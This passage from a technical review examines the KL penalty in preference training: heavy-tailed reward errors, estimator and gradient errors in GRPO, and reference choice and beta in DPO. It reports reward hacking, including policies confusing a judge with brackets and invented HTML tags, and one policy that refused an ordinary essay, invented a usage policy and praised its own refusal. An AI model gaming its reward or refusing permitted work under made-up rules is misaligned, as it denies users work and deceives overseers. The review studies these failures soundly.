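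In this example, however, the gain in V is 1/β, so a weaker penalty gives a better policy. The penalty is therefore unnecessary as a defence in the favourable case, and it fails in the heavy-tailed case.

The remaining case, light-tailed errors that depend on quality, is probably the most realistic. Kwa and colleagues give an example where quality, V, is normal with variance 1, and the error is normal with variance 4 when V lies between −1 and 1 but zero otherwise. The error averages zero at every level of quality. But the highest scores come almost entirely from mediocre responses with large positive errors, so selecting for ever higher scores brings average quality back to its starting level.

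A penalty on drift can help when the reward is accurate near the reference but less accurate further away. Gao and colleagues described how this might happen with answer length. If longer answers are always better in the comparisons, the reward model may learn to score longer answers higher without limit, including at lengths the comparisons didn't cover. They thought failures of this kind mostly explained why their gold reward eventually fell.

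### Do real reward models have heavy tails?

Kwa and colleagues scored 30,000 sequences of random tokens with each of two open reward models, one with 1.4 billion parameters and Starling, with 7 billion. They also used Starling to score 16,000 texts written by Llama 7B-chat, a more realistic reference. Most of the score distributions looked roughly normal, and so light-tailed, but Starling's scores on random tokens were ambiguous.

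They also searched directly for token sequences that Starling would score highly, but found none that offered a large reward gain for little KL divergence, as in the table. The best sequence scored only about 1.9 points above the average, and Llama would almost never generate it. A policy that produced it 1% of the time would gain about 0.02 points of average reward and add about 13 nats of KL divergence.

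This is moderate evidence against catastrophic Goodhart in these two models. The second row of the table depends on responses that occur once in 100 million samples, and 16,000 samples are too few to rule out events that rare. The search fills some of that gap, but it wasn't exhaustive. But a training run would also have trouble finding such responses. InstructGPT's reinforcement learning used 256,000 sampled answers, so it would be unlikely to find one unless less extreme responses led the policy towards it.

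A light-tailed reward is also hard to reconcile with the decline that Gao and colleagues measured, since light-tailed errors shouldn't cause such a decline if they are independent of quality. Kwa and colleagues think the errors probably depend on quality, although OpenAI's reward models may have had heavier tails than the open ones. In either case, they argue, the KL penalty alone can't explain why preference training has worked as well as it has.

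A reward with upper and lower limits, such as a check that returns 0 or 1, prevents the heavy-tailed failure because no response can receive an extreme score. But Kwa and colleagues point out that clipping an unbounded reward can introduce a new error. A stock-trading program trained on clipped profits would get the same reward for a huge loss as for a large one, so training wouldn't teach it to avoid the huge one. A policy can also exploit a bounded reward that is wrong, such as a faulty pass/fail check.

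### Exploits that need little drift

The penalty discourages responses that are improbable under the reference, whether they are good or bad. Suppose the reference shows some behaviour once in a billion responses. A policy that shows it in half of its responses can have a KL divergence from the reference of only 9.7 nats, less than the 10 nats that Ziegler and colleagues allowed for cheerful story continuations. For a policy that shows it once in a thousand responses, the divergence can be only about 0.013 nats. KL is an average over responses, so rare misbehaviour adds very little to it, even if a single instance would do great harm.

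Gao and colleagues made a similar point in general terms, noting that small, well-targeted changes can greatly alter a policy's behaviour within a small KL budget. A policy can also drift a long way in directions that affect neither the proxy reward nor the true reward.

The copying described earlier is a real example of an exploit that incurs only a small KL penalty. Ziegler and colleagues trained their summarizers with this penalty, yet on news articles the share of summaries that began with the article's first three words rose from 10% for the starting model to 78% for the trained policy. That shift requires a KL divergence of at least about 1.25 nats. At the β of 0.1 that the team used for news, this divergence lowers the reward by 0.125 points, or an eighth of a standard deviation. The full change in behaviour may have incurred a larger penalty, but the starting model already copied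 often enough that the penalty was a weak obstacle.

Copying also helped accuracy. The team checked 30 news summaries from each model and found that 29 from the trained policy were accurate, against 6 from the starting model. Labelers rewarded this shortcut, and the penalty did not measure whether it deserved the reward. Improving the reward would have required better labels or instructions.

The team also compared two rewards for cheerful story continuations, one learned from human comparisons and the other from the classifier trained on Amazon reviews. A KL penalty kept both policies close to ordinary fiction, but it didn't make up for the classifier measuring the wrong thing. Labelers preferred the continuations from the policy trained on human comparisons 77% of the time.

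The reversed-sign accident is the extreme case, because its output would have passed a test for gibberish. Evidence that a penalty keeps text readable, including the "These These These" experiment, therefore doesn't show that the penalty keeps the policy doing what people want.

### Other ways to measure drift

The weakness in the worked example comes from the logarithm in the KL divergence. Making a response 100,000 times more likely multiplies its contribution by only log(100,000), or about 11.5. The chi-squared divergence has no logarithm:

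χ²(policy ‖ reference) = Σ policy(y)² / reference(y) − 1

In the worked example, raising a probability from 1/t² to 10/t contributes (10/t)² / (1/t²) = 100 to the chi-squared divergence. The total is therefore about 100 in every row of the table, while the KL falls towards zero. A chi-squared penalty on this particular exploit doesn't shrink as the threshold rises.

A general guarantee exists only for rewards with a finite standard deviation under the reference policy. The rise in average reward then can't exceed that standard deviation multiplied by the square root of the chi-squared divergence, so a policy with a small divergence can't have an enormous average reward. The guarantee doesn't cover the worked example, because a tail of 1/t² makes the standard deviation infinite. The figure of 100 holds only for the example's way of building the policy, and a policy that spread its extra probability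 over many levels of reward could gain as much with a smaller divergence. With a heavier tail, even the simple construction needs little divergence. For a tail of 1/t^1.5, it raises the average reward by about 30, and its chi-squared divergence falls from 1 at t = 10,000 to 0.1 at t = 1,000,000.

The stricter measure, chi-squared divergence, also makes it harder for the model to learn something new. Suppose the reference model gives a correct answer once in 1,000 attempts, and training raises this to 90%. The KL divergence is then 5.9 nats, but the chi-squared divergence is about 809.

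One could also change what the penalty compares. Kwa and colleagues cite Laidlaw, Singhal and Dragan (2024), who showed that a KL penalty on a system's choice of actions can be ineffective and proposed penalising changes in the states it reaches. For example, a robot might reach a place it has never been by making a few slightly unusual movements. This proposal addresses a different problem from the heavy tail, and Kwa and colleagues note that their result still applies if the new penalty uses KL.

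### Tests on newer models

*Examining Reasoning LLMs-as-Judges in Non-Verifiable LLM Post-Training* (Liu, Yu and colleagues, 2026) repeated the gold-and-proxy design with more recent models. The gold judge was gpt-oss-120b, an open-weight OpenAI model that scored each answer from 0 to 9. The researchers used its scores to train smaller judges, with 1.7 to 14 billion parameters, then trained policies against those judges with GRPO. Some of the smaller judges scored answers immediately, and others reasoned in writing first.

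Every policy trained against a judge that didn't reason ended up hacking it. Most reached the top score of 9 from their own judge, while their score from the gold judge fell. Larger judges generally led to a higher peak in the gold judge's score and delayed its decline, but didn't prevent the decline.

Liu and colleagues then tested a KL penalty with the largest of these judges and an 8-billion-parameter Llama policy, using β values of 0, 0.001, 0.01, 0.05 and 0.1. Reward hacking was similar at every value. This is the clearest recent evidence against relying on the penalty, though it comes from one judge and one policy, and a β above 0.1 might have had more effect.

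These values also aren't directly comparable with InstructGPT's, because GRPO divides the rewards in each group by their standard deviation. When nearly all the answers in a group score close to 9, this division magnifies the small differences between their scores. The penalty doesn't grow with those differences, so it may become relatively weaker as the policy learns to get high scores from the judge.

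In the same study, policies trained against the reasoning judges also got high scores from the gold judge, gpt-oss-120b, but the researchers read the answers and found that the policies were exploiting it. Asked for an essay about good habits, one policy refused, invented a usage policy that banned such essays, and added a note praising its own refusal. The gold judge gave this answer full marks. The researchers saw the same strategy in more than 100 answers that they checked by hand. These runs had no KL penalty, so they don't test whether it prevents hacking, but they show that a rising gold score can itself result from hacking when the gold judge is a language model.

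The strongest evidence for the penalty avoids this problem because it comes from math questions with known answers. In *Gradient Regularization Mitigates Reward Hacking in Reinforcement Learning from Human Feedback*, Ackermann, Noukhovitch and colleagues (2026) trained small Qwen models on GSM8K, a set of school math problems. In one version, the reward came from a 1.5-billion-parameter language model that saw the correct answer and graded each response from 1 to 5. In another, it came from a simple program that checked the answer and its format. The team also used a reward model to train models to follow general instructions, and measured how often GPT-4.1 Nano preferred the trained models' answers to reference answers.

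| Task and training reward | Model size | Before RL | No penalty | KL penalty | Gradient regularization |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Math, language-model judge (accuracy) | 0.5B | 3.0% | 20.7% | 24.2% | 41.0% |
| Math, language-model judge (accuracy) | 1.5B | 37.5% | 1.9% | 55.5% | 67.8% |
| Math, program check (accuracy) | 0.5B | 3.0% | 52.1% | 44.2% | 56.2% |
| Math, program check (accuracy) | 1.5B | 37.5% | 72.9% | 72.4% | 75.7% |
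| Instructions, reward model (win rate) | 0.5B | 12.8% | 12.8% | 16.9% | 18.5% |
| Instructions, reward model (win rate) | 1.5B | 20.6% | 21.7% | 27.6% | 29.2% |
| Instructions, reward model (win rate) | 3B | 26.3% | 44.2% | 52.8% | 59.2% |

In the second row, training without a penalty almost destroyed the model's ability to solve the problems, while training with one raised its accuracy 18 points above the starting model's. In the judge experiments where hacking occurred, the policies learned to confuse the judge with extra brackets and made-up HTML tags. Such output is very unlikely under the reference model, so a KL penalty should discourage it.

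The size of that effect is uncertain because it comes from a single run. The team trained the smaller model three times, and its 3.5-point benefit is within the variation between runs. Early stopping might also have recovered some of the lost accuracy, since the smaller model's accuracy without a penalty peaked early and then declined.

The instruction-following results are more directly relevant to early stopping, because Ackermann and colleagues used it in all of those runs, based on the win rate during training, and the penalty still added 4 to 9 points. If the penalty were only a substitute for stopping at the right time, this advantage should mostly have disappeared. Gao and colleagues found instead that all values of β lead along the same curve, but their warning about hyperparameters may explain the difference. The comparison somewhat favours the penalty, because Ackermann and colleagues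 searched for the best β at each model size, and the runs without regularization had no equivalent setting to tune.

With the program check, the penalty lowered the smaller model's accuracy by 8 points and made almost no difference to the larger one's. A program check leaves less to exploit, so restraining the policy can lower accuracy and has little benefit. Reward quality mattered more than the penalty. The larger model reached 72.9% with the program check and no penalty, compared with 55.5% with the language-model judge and a tuned penalty.

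Gradient regularization, which did best in every row, lets the policy move far from the reference but steers it away from steep places in the reward. Its objective is

E[r(y)] − γ · ‖gradient of E[r(y)]‖²

The gradient measures how sharply the average reward changes when the model's parameters change slightly, and γ sets the strength of the term. Similar responses should have similar true quality, so if a small change to a response makes its score collapse, the high score was probably a mistake by the reward model. In one of the judge experiments, the gradient grew sharply when the hacking began.

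Ackermann and colleagues prove a link between flat maxima and accurate rewards. The proof assumes continuous actions and a true reward that changes smoothly, and text doesn't clearly satisfy either condition. The method also can't detect a reward that is wrong over a broad region. If a reward model gives high scores to every long answer, for example, small edits won't change the score much, and gradient regularization could even push the policy towards such answers.

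## How the KL penalty is estimated

Training code estimates the KL divergence by applying a formula to the tokens that the policy generated. Developers use several formulas, so two runs with the same β can restrain the policy differently. The formula that GRPO made popular for training reasoning models turned out to penalise a different kind of drift from the one intended.

### Three ways to estimate one number

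The KL divergence is defined as a sum over all possible responses. With a vocabulary of 100,000 tokens, there are 10^5000 possible responses of 1,000 tokens, so no computer can carry out the sum. But the divergence is also the average of log(policy(y) / reference(y)) over responses y that the policy generates, so it can be estimated from the responses already sampled during training.

The KL at a single token position can be computed exactly by summing over the vocabulary, but the code must then keep the whole distribution instead of one number. In *Approximating KL Divergence* (2020), Schulman, one of PPO's developers, considered it reasonable to store only the sampled log-probability "if KL is just being used as a diagnostic", meaning a number that people watch during a run. According to the RLHF Book lecture on regularization, a very large KL usually means a bug or a broken model.

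The post compares three estimators. Let r = reference(y) / policy(y), where y is a sample from the policy.

- k1 = −log r
- k2 = (log r)² / 2
- k3 = r − 1 − log r

The first, k1, comes straight from the definition, so its average is exactly the KL divergence. A KL divergence can't be negative, but individual k1 values are noisy and are negative whenever the reference gives the sample a higher probability than the policy does. Schulman had used k2 in code because it is never negative and varies less. However, its average only approximates the KL divergence, and is close to it only when the two distributions are similar.

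The formula for k3 removes that bias. The quantity r − 1 averages zero over the policy's samples, because multiplying each policy(y) by reference(y) / policy(y) leaves reference(y), and these probabilities sum to 1. Adding any multiple of r − 1 to k1 therefore leaves the average unchanged. Schulman chose a multiple of 1 because log r never exceeds r − 1, which guarantees that k3 is never negative.

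Schulman tested the estimators on pairs of normal distributions. When the true KL was 0.005 nats, the standard deviation of k1 was 20 times the true value, compared with 1.42 times for k2 and k3. When the true KL was 0.5 nats, k2 had a bias of 25%, while k3 had no bias and a slightly smaller standard deviation. Schulman concluded that k3 "appears to be a strictly better estimator".

That conclusion holds only if the policy is not much narrower than the reference. *Rethinking KL Regularization in RLHF* (Liu, Liu and colleagues, 2026, not the team behind the judge experiments above) uses an example in which the policy has a standard deviation of 0.2 and the reference has a standard deviation of 1. The true KL was 1.13 nats. In four runs of 10,000 samples each, k1 averaged 1.13 in each run, but k3 averaged between 0.66 and 0.98. The exact average of k3 depends on rare samples with enormous values,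 which most runs miss. Training on a reward tends to narrow the policy, so this case is relevant in practice.

### From a measurement to a loss

Early preference training used the k1 estimator and put the penalty in the reward. The code treats the penalty as a constant when computing gradients, so the reinforcement learning algorithm makes heavily penalised tokens less likely, as it would for any other low reward.

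When DeepSeek's researchers introduced GRPO in 2024, they changed the formula for the KL penalty to k3. They also moved the penalty directly into the loss, the function that the optimiser minimises, so that it would not complicate the calculation of advantages. Automatic differentiation then worked out the gradient. The researchers cited Schulman's post for the formula and pointed out that k3 is unbiased and always positive.

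Keeping the advantages simple is a matter of convenience, and the two reasons for using k3 concern how well it estimates KL. But a loss affects training only through its gradient, and Schulman's post is about measuring KL and doesn't discuss gradients.

### A right value with a wrong gradient

Suppose a quantity f depends on the policy's probabilities. Changing the model's parameters changes the average of f in two ways. It changes the value of f for each response, and it changes how often the policy generates each response. The full gradient therefore has two terms:

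gradient of E[f(y)] = E[gradient of f(y)] + E[f(y) · gradient of log policy(y)]

When f is in the loss, automatic differentiation treats the sampled responses as fixed, so it computes only the first term. When f is in the reward, the algorithm uses only the second term. *On a few pitfalls in KL divergence gradient estimation for RL* (Tang and Munos, 2025) works out how this affects each estimator, assuming that the samples come from the current policy.

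With k1 in the loss, the gradient for each sample is the gradient of log policy(y), because the reference is frozen. This gradient averages to zero because the probabilities add up to 1, so the penalty adds noise without restraining the policy. The older recipe, which put k1 in the reward, omitted only this zero-average term, so its gradient was correct.

With k2 in the loss, the gradient for each sample is log(policy(y) / reference(y)) · gradient of log policy(y). Using k1 in the reward gives the same gradient, so k2 gives the right gradient even though its estimate of the KL value is biased.

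With k3 in the loss, the multiplier is 1 − r, and the average is the gradient of KL(reference ‖ policy) instead of the intended KL(policy ‖ reference). Researchers usually call the first the forward KL and the second the reverse KL, although Tang and Munos use the names the other way round.

For example, suppose there are only two tokens. The policy gives them probabilities of 0.9 and 0.1, and the reference gives each 0.5. The gradient of log policy with respect to the first token's logit is 0.1 when the first token is sampled and −0.9 when the second is. For k2 in the loss, the average gradient is

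0.9 · 0.588 · 0.1 + 0.1 · (−1.609) · (−0.9) = 0.198

where 0.588 and −1.609 are the values of log(policy / reference). The same calculation for the other cases gives the following results.

| Estimator | Value, first token | Value, second token | Average value | Gradient in the loss | Gradient in the reward |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| k1 | 0.588 | −1.609 | 0.368 | 0 | 0.198 |
| k2 | 0.173 | 1.295 | 0.285 | 0.198 | −0.101 |
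| k3 | 0.143 | 2.391 | 0.368 | 0.4 | −0.202 |

The true KL is 0.368 nats and its gradient is 0.198. Training lowers the penalty by moving against its gradient, so a positive gradient reduces the first logit and brings the policy back towards the reference. In the loss, k2 gives the correct gradient even though it understates the KL by 23%. The value of k3 equals the true KL, but its gradient in the loss is twice as large as the true one. In the reward, k3 gives a gradient with the wrong sign, which pushes the policy further from the reference.

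Tang and Munos also showed that GRPO's restraint on the policy comes entirely from the r − 1 term that Schulman had added to reduce noise, an effect they call "completely incidental". If the code uses −log r + λ(r − 1), the estimate is unbiased for any λ, but its gradient in the loss is λ times that of the forward KL, so at λ = 0 the penalty does not restrain the policy.

### What the swapped penalty restrains

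Both directions of KL are zero only when the policy equals the reference, so k3 in the loss still pulls the policy toward the reference. But the intended penalty mainly discourages responses that were rare under the reference, while the forward KL mainly discourages dropping common ones.

The best policy for a given reward therefore changes too. With the intended penalty, it is the tilted reference. With the forward KL, Tang and Munos give

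policy*(y) = β · reference(y) / (c − reward(y))

where c is whatever constant makes the probabilities add up to 1. Suppose there are two possible responses, with rewards of 0 and 1, and β is 0.1. The probability of the high-reward response then depends on how common it was under the reference.

| Reference probability of the high-reward response | Best policy, reverse KL (intended) | Best policy, forward KL |
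|---|---|---|
| 1 in 10 | 0.9996 | 0.91 |
| 1 in 1,000 | 0.96 | 0.90 |
| 1 in a million | 0.02 | 0.90 |

In the first row, the forward KL keeps more variety, since the low-reward response keeps a 9% share, while the intended penalty nearly eliminates it. In the last row, the high-reward response could be a trick that exploits the reward model. The intended penalty limits it to about 2% of responses, while the forward KL lets it reach 90%. Giving the trick 90% of the probability results in a forward KL of about 2.3 nats, no matter how rare the trick was under the reference.

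This weakens the main safety argument for the penalty, that it keeps the policy where the reward model is valid. However, the example treats a whole response as one choice. GRPO applies k3 to each token, so a trick that takes many unlikely tokens would be penalised many times, and it would also have to turn up during training first.

Liu and colleagues reach a similar conclusion from the gradient. If a token has a probability of 0.999 under the policy and 0.001 under the reference, the correct multiplier is 6.9, but k3's is 0.999 and cannot exceed 1. They expect this limit to weaken the penalty late in training, when the policy has become much more confident than the reference. The judge experiments in the previous section used GRPO. If they also used GRPO's standard k3 penalty, their finding that no β prevented reward hacking applies to the forward KL, and the intended penalty might have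 done better.

The opposite case causes instability. If a token has a probability of 0.001 under the policy and 0.5 under the reference, the correct multiplier is −6.2, but k3's is −499. The policy rarely samples such a token, but when it does, the update can be very large.

### DeepSeek's correction

GRPO's penalty has another error when the trainer makes several updates from one batch. The samples then come from a slightly older policy, so their average no longer estimates the current policy's KL. According to PyTorch's documentation for its k3 function, *torchrl.objectives.llm.k3 kl token estimate*, the estimate is unbiased only on tokens sampled from the distribution being scored. The standard remedy is to multiply each term by the importance ratio, w = policy(y) / old policy(y). *On the Design of KL-Regularized Policy Gradient Algorithms for LLM Reasoning* (2025) pointed out that GRPO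 omitted this ratio and gave a corrected version.

DeepSeek adopted the same correction in *DeepSeek-V3.2* (2025), the report on one of its later models. The new penalty is w · k3, and it fixes the gradient as well as the stale samples. Writing it out shows why:

w · k3 = [reference(y) − policy(y) + policy(y) · log(policy(y) / reference(y))] / old policy(y)

The first term in the brackets doesn't depend on the policy's parameters, so the reference probability that made k3's multiplier so large drops out. Differentiating the rest gives

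w · log(policy(y) / reference(y)) · gradient of log policy(y)

For each sample, and not only on average, this equals k2's gradient multiplied by the importance ratio. The correction works even when the old and current policies are identical, so that w equals 1, because the gradient of w isn't zero and supplies the missing second term. In the two-token example, that term adds −0.202 to k3's 0.4, which gives the correct 0.198.

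DeepSeek said the correction was for stability. Tokens much less likely under the policy than under the reference had been receiving "disproportionately large, unbounded weights", and the resulting noisy updates could add up and degrade later samples. This explanation is consistent with the algebra, but DeepSeek's account of the correction doesn't include an ablation showing how much it helped.

Other developers switched to k2. *Towards Transparent RAG* (2025), which trains a model to make the evidence behind its answers traceable, replaced GRPO's k3 with k2 because of the gradient. The reasoning model Kimi k1.5 also uses k2 in its update, according to *On numerical issues of divergences between nearly equal distributions* (2026).

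### How much the error changed results

When the policy is close to the reference model, the two directions of KL are nearly equal, so the error hardly matters. Tang and Munos trained an 8-billion-parameter Llama model on math problems with a reward for correct answers. When they plotted reward against KL, runs with k3 in the loss and runs with the correct gradient followed similar curves.

The difference was large when the two models started far apart. In another experiment, Tang and Munos trained an 8-billion-parameter model to match a 70-billion-parameter one by minimising the KL between them, with no other reward. Training with the correct gradient steadily reduced the KL, while training with k3 reduced it only a little. They also found that applying the correct formula token by token leaves out each token's effect on the KL of later tokens. Including that effect reduced the KL faster.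 The match between k2 in the loss and k1 in the reward is therefore exact only when the code treats a response as a whole.

Liu and colleagues compared the estimators in ordinary GRPO training. They trained two Qwen math models on about 7,300 problems. They always sampled from the current policy, set β = 0.5, and put the estimator in the loss. The table shows average scores on math and general reasoning benchmarks.

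| Training | 7B, math | 7B, general | 1.5B, math | 1.5B, general |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Before RL | 19.0 | 15.4 | 16.0 | 3.3 |
| No KL penalty | 41.4 | 54.1 | 31.3 | 28.7 |
| k1 in the loss | 41.8 | 51.5 | 30.9 | 25.3 |
| k2 in the loss | 29.6 | 24.5 | 24.0 | 6.8 |
| k3 in the loss | 31.4 | 25.5 | 24.1 | 8.3 |

The k1 results are close to those without a penalty, as expected from its zero gradient. The 7B policy trained with k1 even drifted further from the reference late in training, probably because of the added noise.

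Liu and colleagues recommend k2 because it kept the policy closer to the reference and made training steadier. But k3 scored slightly higher in every column, by at most 1.8 points, and the scores have no error bars. The experiment also used a β of 0.5, more than 12 times the 0.04 that DeepSeek used in its first GRPO run. At that strength, both penalties prevented much of the learning, so the experiment is weak evidence about which is better at a more usual setting.

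The clearest evidence that the error lowers performance comes from Shah, Obando-Ceron and colleagues (2025), in *A Comedy of Estimators*. They trained Qwen2.5-7B and Llama-3.1-8B-Instruct on math problems, with β between 0.05 and 1, and tested k1 and k3 in both the reward and the loss. Runs with k3 in the reward collapsed partly or completely at every β, which fits its wrong-signed gradient in the two-token example. Some runs with k1 in the loss became unstable. Training was stable with k1 in the reward and with k3 in the loss.

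Of those two, k1 in the reward gave better results. At β = 0.05, Qwen scored an average of 6% higher on math and 19% higher on college physics, chemistry and biology questions than it did with k3 in the loss. For Llama, the gains were 16% and 4%. Each result averages three training seeds, so chance is a less likely explanation than in the comparison by Liu and colleagues.

Shah and colleagues also tested the same estimator in both the reward and the loss, which supplies both terms of the gradient. Even k3 did better this way than in the loss alone. This supports the explanation that the gradient was the problem, since the formula for k3 hadn't changed.

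Some of the gap may still be due to the strength of the penalty rather than the direction of its gradient. The same β restrains the model by different amounts depending on the gradient used, and lower values of β generally led to higher scores in these experiments. Tang and Munos compared runs at equal KL and found almost no difference, while Shah and colleagues compared them at equal β. A developer who tuned β separately for each estimator might therefore find a smaller gap.

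Shah and colleagues also tested asynchronous training, in which the policy learns from samples that are several updates old. Some runs without a penalty became unstable, and adding either k1 to the reward or k3 to the loss stabilised them. None of the penalties has an exactly correct gradient in this setting, so a penalty evidently doesn't need one to stabilise training. But k1 in the reward scored higher than k3 in the loss.

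Stability is less certain for other kinds of model. *Principled RL for Diffusion LLMs Emerges from a Sequence-Level Perspective* (2025) tested models that produce text by refining many tokens at once. Training was unstable with the k1 and k3 estimators but smooth with k2.

Standard language models trained with k3 in the loss have achieved strong results, including DeepSeek's R1, an influential reasoning model. R1's success shows that using the wrong gradient doesn't always ruin a training run, though any weak penalty might have worked as well.

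The math experiments by all three teams rewarded correct answers, which leaves little room for reward hacking. These experiments therefore don't test what happens when a flawed reward model gives a high score to a response that the reference model would almost never produce, which is where the forward KL looks weakest in theory.

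## Which model serves as the reference

The formula for the best policy holds for any reference, so developers must choose one on other grounds. Since 2019 they have used a pretrained model with rescaled logits, a model trained on human demonstrations, and a model from an earlier round of preference training. These models behave very differently, so staying close to the reference can't be safe in the same sense for all of them.

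### The checkpoint at hand

Ziegler and colleagues used GPT-2, a pretrained OpenAI model with 774 million parameters, as the reference and divided its logits by a temperature below 1. For the story tasks, they first trained it further on BookCorpus, a large collection of books. The prompts were excerpts from the same books, and labelers judged only style. The team therefore had a reason to preserve this particular model's behaviour, since it reflected ordinary storytelling, which the labels did not cover.

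The team also wanted the penalty to keep the policy where the reward model was valid, but a different reference would suit that purpose better. In the runs where they kept retraining the reward model on the policy's latest responses, the range where it was valid moved with the policy, while the reference stayed fixed.

Stiennon and colleagues used a model trained on human-written summaries of Reddit posts as the reference. The policy and the reward model both started from it, and labelers compared some of its summaries, so it is reasonable to expect accurate rewards near the reference. But labelers also compared human-written summaries and summaries from later policies, so the reward model's training data extended well beyond the reference's own output. The reference was also not especially good at summarising. Labelers gave a perfect overall score to 20% of the summaries from its 6.7-billion-parameter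 version, compared with 45% for the policy trained from it.

The reference for InstructGPT was also a model trained on demonstrations. The team tried several versions of it as starting points for reinforcement learning, varying the number of passes over the demonstrations and the share of pretraining text mixed in. The choice had little effect on final ratings. The team then used the version they picked as the reference too, without giving a separate reason for doing so.

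Dai, Pan and colleagues (2023) used a moving reference in *Safe RLHF*. They ran three rounds of preference training, and the reference in each round was the model that the round started from, so round two penalised drift from the model that round one produced. The paper describes this procedure without giving a reason for it, but it does explain why the first round started from Alpaca-7B, a small open model. Alpaca-7B was a manageable size, worked as a basic assistant, and gave both harmless and harmful answers, which made improvements easier to see.

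A policy that stayed very close to Alpaca-7B would have kept giving harmful answers. For safety, Dai and colleagues relied on a separate cost model trained on labels of harmfulness. They then trained the policy to maximise a reward for helpfulness while trying to keep the average cost below a limit.

In all four projects, the reference was the model that reinforcement learning started from. Only the story tasks came with an argument that this model's behaviour was worth keeping.

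### How DPO builds the reference in

DPO has no separate penalty that a developer could switch off, because the reference is part of the loss. Rafailov, Sharma and colleagues (2023), in *Direct Preference Optimization*, began with the optimum of the penalised objective:

policy*(y) = reference(y) · exp(r(y)/β) / Z

Taking logarithms and solving for the reward gives

r(y) = β · log(policy*(y) / reference(y)) + β · log Z

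Computing Z would require a sum over all possible responses. But the Bradley-Terry model uses only the difference between two rewards for the same prompt, and β · log Z is the same in both, so it cancels. Putting the model in training in place of policy* and applying the usual loss for comparisons gives

loss = −log σ(β · log(policy(chosen) / reference(chosen)) − β · log(policy(rejected) / reference(rejected)))

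Each term β · log(policy / reference) acts as an implicit reward. Training starts with the policy equal to the reference, so both ratios are 1 and the predicted preference is 50%. For the predicted preference for the chosen response to reach 88%, its implicit reward must exceed the rejected response's by 2. The log-ratios must then differ by 2/β, which is 20 nats at β = 0.1. If both responses have 300 tokens, training can produce this gap by making each chosen token about 3% more likely and each rejected token about 3% less likely. At β = 0.01 the gap is 200 nats, and each token's probability has to change by a factor of about 1.4.

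The gradient shows how narrow the reference's role is. For any reference, each update raises the log-probability of the chosen response and lowers that of the rejected one. The reference affects only the weight of the update:

β · σ(implicit reward of rejected − implicit reward of chosen)

The weight is large when the ratios rank the pair wrongly and shrinks as the ranking becomes correct. Rafailov and colleagues found that a version without this weighting could cause the model to degenerate.

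Training can rank the ratios correctly and still leave the policy more likely to write the rejected response. Suppose the reference is 100 times as likely to write the rejected response as the chosen one. If the trained policy is only 10 times as likely to do so, the chosen response has the higher implicit reward, but the policy still writes the rejected one far more often.

Rafailov and colleagues recommended using the demonstration-trained model as the reference whenever it is available, because preference datasets usually contain responses sampled from that model. For a dialogue dataset from Anthropic, whose responses came from an unknown model, they trained a substitute on the preferred responses. This was meant to reduce the mismatch between the reference and the source of the data. Their argument is about matching the data, so it would apply equally to a dataset from a badly behaved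 model.

### The default β of 0.1

In the DPO paper's experiment on writing positive film reviews, Rafailov and colleagues tried β values of 0.05, 0.1, 1 and 5. For summarization, they acknowledged that they "did not meaningfully tune" β. Zephyr, an open chat model released later in 2023, used a β of 0.1. The developers of Tulu 2, another open model, adopted Zephyr's training recipe, including that value.

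The same number means something different in other recipes. In DPO, the reward has a fixed scale, because a gap of 1 between two rewards always means a 73% chance that the higher-reward response is preferred. Ziegler and colleagues also used 0.1 for news summaries, but with rewards rescaled to a standard deviation of 1.

Liu, Liu and Cohan (2024), a different team from the two Liu teams in earlier sections, tested the default in *Understanding Reference Policies in Direct Preference Optimization*. They trained the starting models of Zephyr and Tulu 2, each with about 7 billion parameters, on 64,000 pairs of responses that GPT-4 had scored. They measured how often GPT-4 preferred the trained models' answers to its own on the 804 instructions in AlpacaEval 2, correcting for the answers' length.

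| β | Zephyr's starting model | Tulu 2's starting model |
|---|---|---|
| Before DPO | 7.57 | 8.50 |
| 0.1 | 14.03 | 9.38 |
| 0.05 | 13.29 | 9.96 |
| 0.02 | 16.06 | 10.46 |
| 0.01 | 16.25 | 7.86 |
| 0.005 | 12.36 | degenerate |

The best values of β are five to ten times smaller than the default of 0.1, and scores fall quickly when β is lower still. At β = 0.01, the best value for Zephyr's model, Tulu's model was worse than before training. So the default was a cautious setting that gave up some quality. For Zephyr's model, the scores at neighbouring values are close enough that chance could reorder some of them.

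Ranking responses by the ratio of the policy's probability to the reference's was also much more accurate than ranking them by the policy's probability alone. With Zephyr's model at β = 0.1, the implicit reward, which is based on that ratio, ranked 72% of held-out pairs correctly, but the policy gave the better response the higher probability in only 49.5% of them. At β = 0.01, the figures were 75% and 60.5%. The larger β kept the policy closer to the reference, even where the reference ranked the worse response higher.

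When β was small, the largest changes were concentrated in a few tokens. Training lowered the probability of the end-of-response token the most, so responses became longer. For some tokens, the average log-probability dropped by about 10 nats. Liu and colleagues concluded that a constraint on whole responses doesn't prevent extreme changes to individual tokens.

A positive β also doesn't guarantee that the policy stays near the reference. Each pair usually has just one label, and the loss on that pair keeps falling as the gap between the implicit rewards grows, so it has no minimum at any finite gap. If 70% of labelers had preferred one response and 30% the other, the loss would be lowest at a gap of log(0.7/0.3), or about 0.85. With single labels, the policy stops moving because the weight on each update shrinks and training ends. Liu and colleagues give this tendency to overfit as the reason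 for IPO, a later variant of DPO. They chose their own checkpoints by the loss on held-out pairs, which is a form of early stopping.

Using the same β for every pair may also be the wrong design. In *KL Penalty Control via Perturbation for Direct Preference Optimization*, Lee, Han and colleagues (2025) adjust β for each pair. They estimate how the policy would behave at a slightly lower and a slightly higher β by mixing its logits with the reference's, which the trainer has already computed. They use the lower value for a pair if it would separate the chosen response from the rejected one more clearly, and the higher value if that would. The average β over the batch becomes the starting β for the next step. This method did better than standard DPO and most of its variants on general chatbot benchmarks.

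Lee and colleagues treat the penalty as a trust region, a zone around the reference in which the optimiser can take steps without spoiling the optimisation. Their argument does not require the reference to behave well.

### Swapping in a stronger model

If a model is used as the reference only because it is at hand, a better model might give better results. Liu and colleagues kept the same two starting models but replaced the reference with either Mistral-7B-Instruct-v0.2, which scores 20.55 on AlpacaEval 2, or Llama-3-70B-Instruct, which scores 34.40. The table gives the best result over all values of β.

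| Reference | Zephyr's starting model | Tulu 2's starting model |
|---|---|---|
| The starting model itself | 16.25 | 10.46 |
| Mistral-7B-Instruct-v0.2 | 20.25 | 7.85 |
| Llama-3-70B-Instruct | 15.37 | 11.17 |

The usual choice was not the best for either model, but a stronger reference could do harm. Tulu's model got worse with the Mistral reference at every β, and it degenerated at 0.1 and below. Liu and colleagues suggest that the reference must resemble the model in training. Zephyr's starting model is from the Mistral family, and Tulu's is from the Llama family. This explanation is plausible, but it is still a guess because it is based on two models and two references.

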